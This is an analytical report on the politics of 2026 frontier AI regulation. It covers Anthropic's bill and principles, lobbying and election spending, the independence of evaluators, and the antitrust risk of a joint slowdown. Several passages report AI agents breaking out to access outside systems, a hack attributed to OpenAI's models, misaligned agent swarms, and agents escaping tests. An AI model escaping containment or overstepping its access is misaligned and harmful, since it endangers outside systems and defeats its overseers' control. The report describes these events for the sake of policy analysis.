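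The Hugging Face hack would not have met the standard. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that under such high thresholds the hack would not even have triggered a duty to report. Cimino contradicts him, saying the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks out and gains access to outside systems. Cimino also says a court could halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its public release. Mowshowitz accepts that this is a big improvement on earlier rules.

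Opinions of the draft varied even among people who want strict laws. Bullock first called it "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing anything, though he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author, called it "astonishingly bad". *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) includes both reactions, along with Bullock's suggestion that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit these powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly. The June suspension makes this explanation plausible. Mowshowitz gives a less charitable version. He thinks the company feared having rules enforced against itself more than it feared the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

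Anthropic's draft would be an odd way to capture a licensing agency. A company attempting that would want the agency to have wide discretion, expecting to benefit from that discretion. The draft proposed taking discretion away from the executive branch and giving the decision to a court. Cheap, self-certified evaluators would also have made compliance easier for any small developer the law covered.

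On 18 October Cimino admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The Russian article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports that Anthropic would also reconsider the risk thresholds and clarify how the government could block a model. The company also promised proposals on evaluators, including measures to stop developers from seeking out the most lenient one. It had not published a revised text when the article appeared on 22 October.

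### The five principles of 30 November

Amodei's next proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was much stricter. It set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a link between the pace of development and the state of safety measures. The table compares his principles with the draft from six weeks earlier.

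| | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Safety framework and reports on new models | Also required before training or internal use |
| Who tests | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or testers they license |
| Who can block a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
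| Speed limit | None of Amodei's pacing proposals | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build later ones |
| Link to safety measures | None in general | Possible block on training or use if abilities pass set limits without better safeguards |
| State laws | Overrides some on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Mostly a minimum that states may exceed |

The details come from summaries in Hot Air and in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and from passages that thezvi quotes. Amodei also wrote that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness, which is the opposite of the bargain in SB 3444.

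Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily. InfoCom reports that the company moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could work on security and alignment. It also plans to try a 14-day wait before using a new model in research on later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days. A cynic would say that the company wants to slow its rivals more than itself, but a sincere company would also ask for more than it does alone. If it waited 90 days by itself, its rivals would gain a 90-day advantage, while a rule that applied to all of them would not put any of them behind.

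Politics had also changed. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. A company that expected a stricter Congress might offer stricter principles to influence the resulting law. It might equally have proposed them because they now had a chance of passing, or because critics had persuaded it that the October draft was a mistake.

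By then Bullock had become more critical of Anthropic. He called the essay very good, but said that the company had supported only one federal bill, its October draft, which did none of the sensible things the essay describes. He predicted that Anthropic would oppose strong laws in practice, and proposed testing this by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and asking the company whether it supports it. Common Dreams also reports a different worry from the AI Futures Project researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield. They said that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so official testing might amount to regulatory capture, with companies continuing to act dangerously with official approval.

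### Two predictions

If safety rules protect the largest AI companies, those companies should support binding ones. From 2023 to 2025 they mostly opposed them. Google and Meta fought SB 1047 and reportedly lobbied for the ban on state laws. OpenAI proposed licences in 2023, then opposed the most demanding American bill and asked for relief from state laws. Anthropic supported binding rules more often than the others, but it was much smaller than Google or OpenAI when it first asked for mandatory testing. By October 2026 it had become one of the market leaders and had drafted a bill that would have made it hard to block a model. The capture theory predicts instead that its support for government control would have grown with its market share.

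OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests in 2026 fit the prediction better, since both companies now lead the market and both want compulsory testing. Their positions on exemptions fit it less well, because a company using a law to raise its rivals' costs should want it to cover as many rivals as possible, and both companies say they want to exempt small developers. The prediction could still hold for mid-sized rivals such as Cursor, which Anthropic's low compute threshold would probably cover.

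The other prediction is that companies want weak rules, so they should support mild laws and oppose strict ones. This describes Google, Meta and OpenAI up to 2025 fairly well, although Meta refused even a voluntary code in Europe. It also fits OpenAI's habit of welcoming laws once they had passed. It explains Anthropic less well. Anthropic opposed both the ban on state laws and the immunity in SB 3444, which a company that simply wanted weak rules would have welcomed. Its October draft fits the prediction but its November principles do not, so a bill based on those principles would be a very informative test.

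OpenAI's change of position in August and September could support either prediction. Its models had just hacked another company, and by October eight states were suing to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI might sincerely have wanted better rules. It might also have preferred a moderate federal law, passed quickly, to whatever judges and angrier legislators would impose later.

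A simpler explanation for many of the positions is that companies support rules requiring what they already do. The big laboratories were publishing safety plans before SB 53 made them compulsory. OpenAI built closer monitoring after the hack and then asked California to require it, and Anthropic let in embedded evaluators before asking Congress for them. Each request would require little new work from the company making it and more from a less prepared rival. This is one of the clues Yandle advised people to look for, although an honest company would also recommend precautions it had tried and found useful. The explanation doesn't fit SB 3444, which would have given developers a new protection.

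Supporting transparency while resisting liability fits both predictions. A large company that wants weak rules could take this position because a report costs it little, while a lawsuit after a disaster could cost it billions. A large company that wants protection from smaller rivals could take it too, because the cost of a report falls hardest on companies with the least money, and liability is the one burden in the table that falls hardest on those with the most. We can't tell the two motives apart from this pattern. Of the two companies whose views on both subjects are clear, only OpenAI follows it. In 2024 Anthropic asked for penalties after harm instead of supervision beforehand, and by 2026 it wanted both.

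## How companies influence AI policy: interviews, public comments and spending

Companies usually state their positions on bills in public. They also influence policy through private meetings, the research that officials read, campaign money and the experts who check their models. Some of this leaves no record, so researchers have had to interview people who saw it happen or count what was recorded, such as public comments and spending.

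### What policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American specialists in AI policy. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, and did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence government and asked which mattered most for AI.

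| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: meetings, dinners, events and formal lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or releasing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
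| Media capture: sponsored articles, shared events and friendships | 7 |

Experts mentioned donations and gifts in only four interviews. As examples of agenda-setting, they described companies telling officials that regulation would let China win, and publishing their own safety policies, which then became the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else in the room.

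Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One thought developers had not yet made enough money to seek regulatory barriers, which may have been true in early 2024 but isn't now. The other said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, though that argument applies only to frontier laboratories. The former staffer suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law so that competitors had to match them.

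Interviews can reveal dinners and phone calls that no register records. But the 17 people interviewed, some of them found through the researchers' acquaintances, are not a representative sample, and the counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Most of the 17 did not believe that American AI policy had been captured at that point.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

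American agencies usually invite written comments before they make a rule. In one theory of capture, well-funded companies use this procedure to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can answer. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this theory on 40 federal consultations about AI, which drew 13,698 comments. After removing duplicates, mass-campaign letters and comments shorter than two pages, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

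Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any group except individuals. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as comments from businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, so companies may leave the formal argument to them.

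More than half of the 779 organisations in that part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made 55 per cent of these self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture by information. That seems right for citations, but a developer's real advantage is what it knows about its own unpublished models, and it can describe an internal test without citing anything. The business category also includes many firms that don't develop AI models. Because many of the consultations never led to a rule, the researchers could not measure whether the comments had any effect. Some earlier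 studies they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but a study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), as Tran and colleagues summarise it, that companies' technical claims about safety can divert officials from binding oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the companies. Their examples can show how safety language might weaken a law, but not how often it does. It is also hard to tell from the examples whether a company invented a safety technique to avoid regulation, or invented it to prevent harm and later found it useful in a meeting with officials. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, SB 3444, is close to what they describe, since it would have given developers protection from lawsuits if they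 published their safety reports.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

According to figures from the campaign group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them. In federal disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying, and Meta reported about $26 million. Meta's total covers all its federal lobbying, including on privacy and child safety. None of the totals includes lobbying of state governments, which have passed most of the AI laws.

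Election spending was much larger. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, opposed each other over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future started in August 2025, and Public First was started a few months later to oppose it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

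| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main named backers | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife; Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| What it wanted | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
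| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Anthropic's donation could still help campaigns indirectly by paying for the group's other work, which would leave the group more to spend on elections.

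Leading the Future and Public First spent roughly equal amounts, and which one spent more depends on the count. Public First's total of $63 million is higher, but the two totals may not count the same things. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million, which would leave Public First with about $23 million. Both networks spent little on most general-election races, so Public First's $63 million probably includes advertising or transfers that were not counted as primary spending.

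Donors who want light regulation had far more to spend than those on the other side. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to Republicans. Some of that is presumably the money Leading the Future spent, and these donors also care about other issues, such as cryptocurrency. Some of their money was also harder to trace. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays an Intercept finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

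Leading the Future's win rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. His defeat then hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a further gift of $25 million. In South Carolina, Leading the Future and a linked committee spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator, Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help.

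Political spending did not always win agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI rules. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats are about to control both houses of Congress, and one of them, Representative Lori Trahan, is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

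The industry was divided. OpenAI's president financed the campaign against strict safety rules, which suggests that the largest developers did not all expect such rules to protect them. However, he gave his own money, and by September OpenAI was asking Congress for binding rules. Anthropic, a market leader, helped to pay for Public First's campaign for stricter laws. This fits the capture objection, but it also fits a company that believed its own warnings. Some of the candidates Public First backed had written laws that exempt small developers from most or all duties, which is hard to explain if the purpose was to burden those developers.

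A Leading the Future spokesman pointed out that no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A group trying to block or weaken a bill needs support from fewer senators than a group trying to pass one, so equal spending by the two networks did not give them equal influence.

### Ties between Anthropic and its evaluators

Embedded evaluators see more of a company than any official does. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with public money, and METR does not accept money from the companies it evaluates or their employees, as El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports. METR does accept free computing and access to models from those companies. Hot Air goes too far in claiming that Anthropic has built or funded the only institutions able to do this work.

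METR announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, as well as organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where charity does the most good and has long funded research on AI risk. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at the last two.

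In September, two days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that wealth from Anthropic indirectly funds METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the alleged links but does not verify them. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early backers of Anthropic and moved a stake in the company into a nonprofit in 2025. Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8 per cent, which could have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Bass says that this wealth supports Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two charitable bodies linked to the couple, and that they support METR.

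Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not gone to his organisation. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and joined Anthropic in 2025.

Moskovitz's reply addresses personal greed but not the foundation's own financial incentive. If the foundation holds $7 billion of Anthropic's shares, a damning report that cut their value by 1 per cent would leave it with $70 million less to give away, about as much as METR raised in those six months. A grant-maker might mind that even if nobody's salary depended on it. Whether METR would face any pressure as a result depends on how much of its money comes from Moskovitz's charities, which Protos did not check.

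The social ties are better documented, because METR disclosed them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

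*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the complaint to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. Bak-Coleman traces people who moved between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Guidelight's chief executive, for example, had previously worked at OpenAI and at a charity that funds AI safety. He does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. He relies on a test in METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He also asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies.

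The comparison is fair on public trust but weaker on motive, because METR's donors mostly gave out of fear of AI, while few people fund oil inspectors because they fear oil. Bass's theory also requires the evaluators both to spread alarm about AI and to reassure people about Anthropic. These aims are somewhat at odds, since an alarming report on Claude would help the case for regulation but might drive away Anthropic's customers. Researchers could test for favouritism by comparing METR's findings on Anthropic's models with those of a tester outside this network, such as the British institute. If METR consistently found Claude safer than outside testers did, and there was no such gap for OpenAI's models, the critics would have a strong case.

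### What Anthropic and METR have agreed

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition, but it is less clear whether it meets the second, because six of its employees now work in Anthropic's offices, using its hardware and systems.

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR evaluators have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant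 control over what reviewers could publish, so the final terms were probably a concession by Anthropic.

METR also keeps its embedded team apart from the rest of its staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in a lower tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership to sell services built on Claude, which gives it a more direct commercial interest in Anthropic than any documented for METR.

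Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. If METR published something damaging, Anthropic could decline to renew the agreement without breaching it.

The Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, does not solve this problem. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that it does not address evaluators who soften a report in the hope of being invited back. He writes that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Donors to an evaluator may also hold undisclosed stakes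 in AI companies.

### Public money and rules for staff

Governments could pay for the testing, as Britain does. Testers would then no longer rely on donors or be chosen by the developer, but they would depend on politicians. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in the same year that its officials might have been testing Anthropic's models, and government testers could have felt some pressure to find fault with them.

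Another method is to charge the developers, put the money in a common fund and let an agency assign the evaluators. There is good evidence for this from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution.

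The last step would be difficult for an AI agency, because a smokestack can be rechecked with an instrument, while rechecking a judgement about a model takes another expert team. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of evaluators, because if only two or three organisations were qualified, each would soon have worked for every developer. Even so, stopping developers from choosing and paying their evaluators would remove the incentive that Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 leaves in place.

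Amodei's November principles would let governments supply the embedded evaluators or license private ones. If a statute guaranteed the evaluators access, developers could no longer withdraw it, which would answer one of Gyges's main objections. The first licences would probably still go to METR and similar organisations, because few others have the skills, so the social ties would remain.

Government agency staff would face the same problem. Experts told Wei and colleagues that movement between government and AI companies would increase once regulations took effect, and one compared the field to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were few credible experts outside the industry. Another expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. That would give officials who want those jobs a reason to accommodate the companies.

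American law is already stricter on this point than AEF-1. It generally bars federal officials from working on a matter that affects a company they are negotiating a job with, and it limits what some senior officials may do for a new employer after they leave. Legislators could extend these rules to licensed private evaluators and require both officials and evaluators to sell any shares in AI companies. A long ban on hiring from the companies would exclude many of the applicants an agency most needs. A narrower rule would keep a former OpenAI engineer away from OpenAI's models for two years but allow work on Google's. The engineer would have to sell any OpenAI shares first, because a bad report on Google might raise their value.

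## Agreements to slow down, and competition law

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, the second of which, after embedded evaluators, was for the leading companies to agree on limits to how fast they improve their models. Of the precautions in this debate, a joint slowdown is the most open to the charge of protecting incumbents, because it limits competition directly. An audit costs a company money but leaves it free to compete, whereas a joint slowdown requires companies to discuss their plans and agree not to outdo each other for a while.

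AI companies could also profit from an agreement to slow down. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to stop the other from taking their customers. If both cut their spending to $6 billion and no other company offers customers a better model, each keeps its customers and saves $4 billion a year. They would have a reason to slow down even if AI were perfectly safe.

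Members of a cartel willingly limit their own output as long as the others do too, so a company that accepts such limits can look sincere by Yandle's clues even if it is not.

A request for a joint slowdown is poor evidence of a company's motive, because a company that was sincere about safety would want an agreement too. Slowing down alone would only hand customers to its rivals.

### What Amodei asked for

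In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

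He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not to stop training them.

Anthropic committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that coordination would let companies do this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Supporters can read that as removing the penalty for caution, while critics can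 read it as a promise that the leading companies will keep their lead.

He admitted that parts of the second step were legally difficult. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request that the government mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. Officials would not have to take part, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate.

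In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had already examined an earlier Anthropic essay that raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and it warned that antitrust law might prevent one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had also argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from useful cooperation such as joint safety testing.

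Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin giving the public confidence in its safety. Lehane then said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that he saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with them.

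By October, AI companies had apparently asked for much more than Amodei's waiver for conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that they had approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. That request could be consistent with Lehane's remark if he meant only discussions about safety and not an agreement on speed.

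### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price fixing, without considering any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A statute on cooperative research partly protects joint research ventures by guaranteeing them the rule of reason and reducing damages for those that notify the government, but an agreement to do less research is unlikely to qualify as one.

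Governments have prosecuted agreements of this kind before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring, under cover of joint research, to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both cases concerned holding back technology that protected the public, whereas Amodei wants to delay technology he considers dangerous.

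That difference may not help the companies much in an American court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI company could still argue that an agreement improved competition, for example by making customers trust the products more, but it could not easily argue that less competition was good.

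### Replies from Washington

Sacks replied "go ahead" on 13 September. In the post, which Townhall reproduces, he told Amodei and Altman that they set the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that a company whose product enabled a serious cyberattack would face enormous claims for damages, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face attack, he thought it was good business to give up some power for reliability.

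Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the attack without any exemption. But his reasons are weaker for the largest dangers. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so damages of hundreds of billions of dollars would not fully deter it, and the customers of a faster rival may not notice a risk that falls mostly on strangers. Sacks also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the two companies to "agree not to build it", but a literal agreement of that kind is what competition lawyers warn about.

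Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law with the Justice Department, responded two days later. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and called the combination "moat-digging".

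Ferguson's suspicion of combining coordination among the leading companies with rules that keep newcomers out makes economic sense. If the leaders coordinated, customers would move to newcomers unless rules kept them out. Without coordination, the leaders would still have to compete with each other even if such rules existed. The two together would therefore protect them from competition far more than either would alone. However, the argument depends on the rules covering newcomers, and the revenue floors in the state laws exempt most of them from the heaviest duties.

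Former officials appointed by President Biden were sceptical for a different reason. Lina Khan, who preceded Ferguson at the FTC, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous, unvetted or defective products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. A legal analysis published by Mondaq reports these replies, along with an offer from Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern.

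Kanter's point applies much better to joint testing and warnings about attacks than to an agreement to slow down. Khan's point is strongest for products already on the market. Much of the danger Amodei described arises inside a laboratory before a product goes on sale, although the Hugging Face attack was a crime under ordinary law.

Many people outside the agencies also doubted the exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies could not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts in Congress. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse" but still proposed a way to structure talks about safety. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)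 published answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption and wanted official guidance instead, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. The Chamber is a business lobby, so its panel was not hostile to large companies.

### The cybersecurity model and its limits

Woodward alluded to a joint statement that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014. Companies had worried that telling competitors about hacking attempts might look like collusion. The agencies explained that properly designed sharing of technical information, such as the signature of a piece of malware or a way to block it, was unlikely to break antitrust law. Such information helps companies defend themselves and reveals little about prices, costs, customers or business plans.

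Much of what AI developers might want to share fits this description. One developer could warn others about a trick that makes models ignore their safeguards, or describe how its agents escaped from a test. The 2014 statement is much less reassuring for a company that tells a rival it will hold back a model until June if the rival does the same. A release date is a business plan, and an agreement about it limits what customers can buy. Some information falls in between. A laboratory that reports an alarming result from an unreleased model also reveals roughly how capable that model is, which helps a rival decide how aggressively to develop its own.

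Such a statement also protects companies only from the agencies that issue it. The same is true of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. Judges may find such documents persuasive, but customers and state governments can still sue.

In 2015 Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, even though the agencies had already said that such sharing was unlikely to be illegal. The law explicitly did not permit price fixing or the sharing of plans for future competition. It is a precedent for the narrow waiver Amodei requested, but a poor one for an agreement on the pace of development, which would be an agreement about future competition.

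In December 2024, the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update. A Lawfare article argues that the agencies could use new guidance to promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help companies planning joint tests, but it would not tell them whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

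### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, before any guidance had been issued, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products, making subscriptions worth less than they would otherwise have been. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want an injunction and triple damages.

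The plaintiffs rely on public statements, not leaked documents or secret witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk, and OpenAI's refusal to wait for one as a sign of intent. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware), they date the coordination from July, when leading laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development.

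The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to the companies asking Congress or an agency for regulation. They also do not allege that the companies invented the danger, and their lead lawyer says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements control its safety.

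The plaintiffs will have trouble proving that the companies made an agreement and that it caused harm. Endorsing an essay is not obviously the same as making an agreement, especially when the essay said that part of the plan needed the government's permission. Each company also had its own reasons to slow down after the summer's incidents, so it would be hard to show which delays came from an agreement and how much better the models would otherwise have been. Lehane's statement that the companies had been working together for weeks may help the plaintiffs, depending on what the companies discussed.

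By mid-November, the case had reached only procedural questions, not whether anyone broke the law. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, and that the plaintiffs opposed this. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case.

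Even a weak case could make companies cautious. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $12 each in a year, the damages would be $240 million, or $720 million when tripled. A company that feared damages that large might avoid useful talks about safety as well as talks about speed, which is the problem Felstead described.

### Who gains from a slowdown

The effect on competition depends on which companies the limit covers. Suppose a leader's models score 100 on some measure of ability and a follower's models score 95. The leader improves by 10 points a year and the follower by 14, because the follower can copy published methods and train on cheaper chips. The table gives their scores after one year under different limits. All the numbers are invented.

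| Limit | Leader | Follower |
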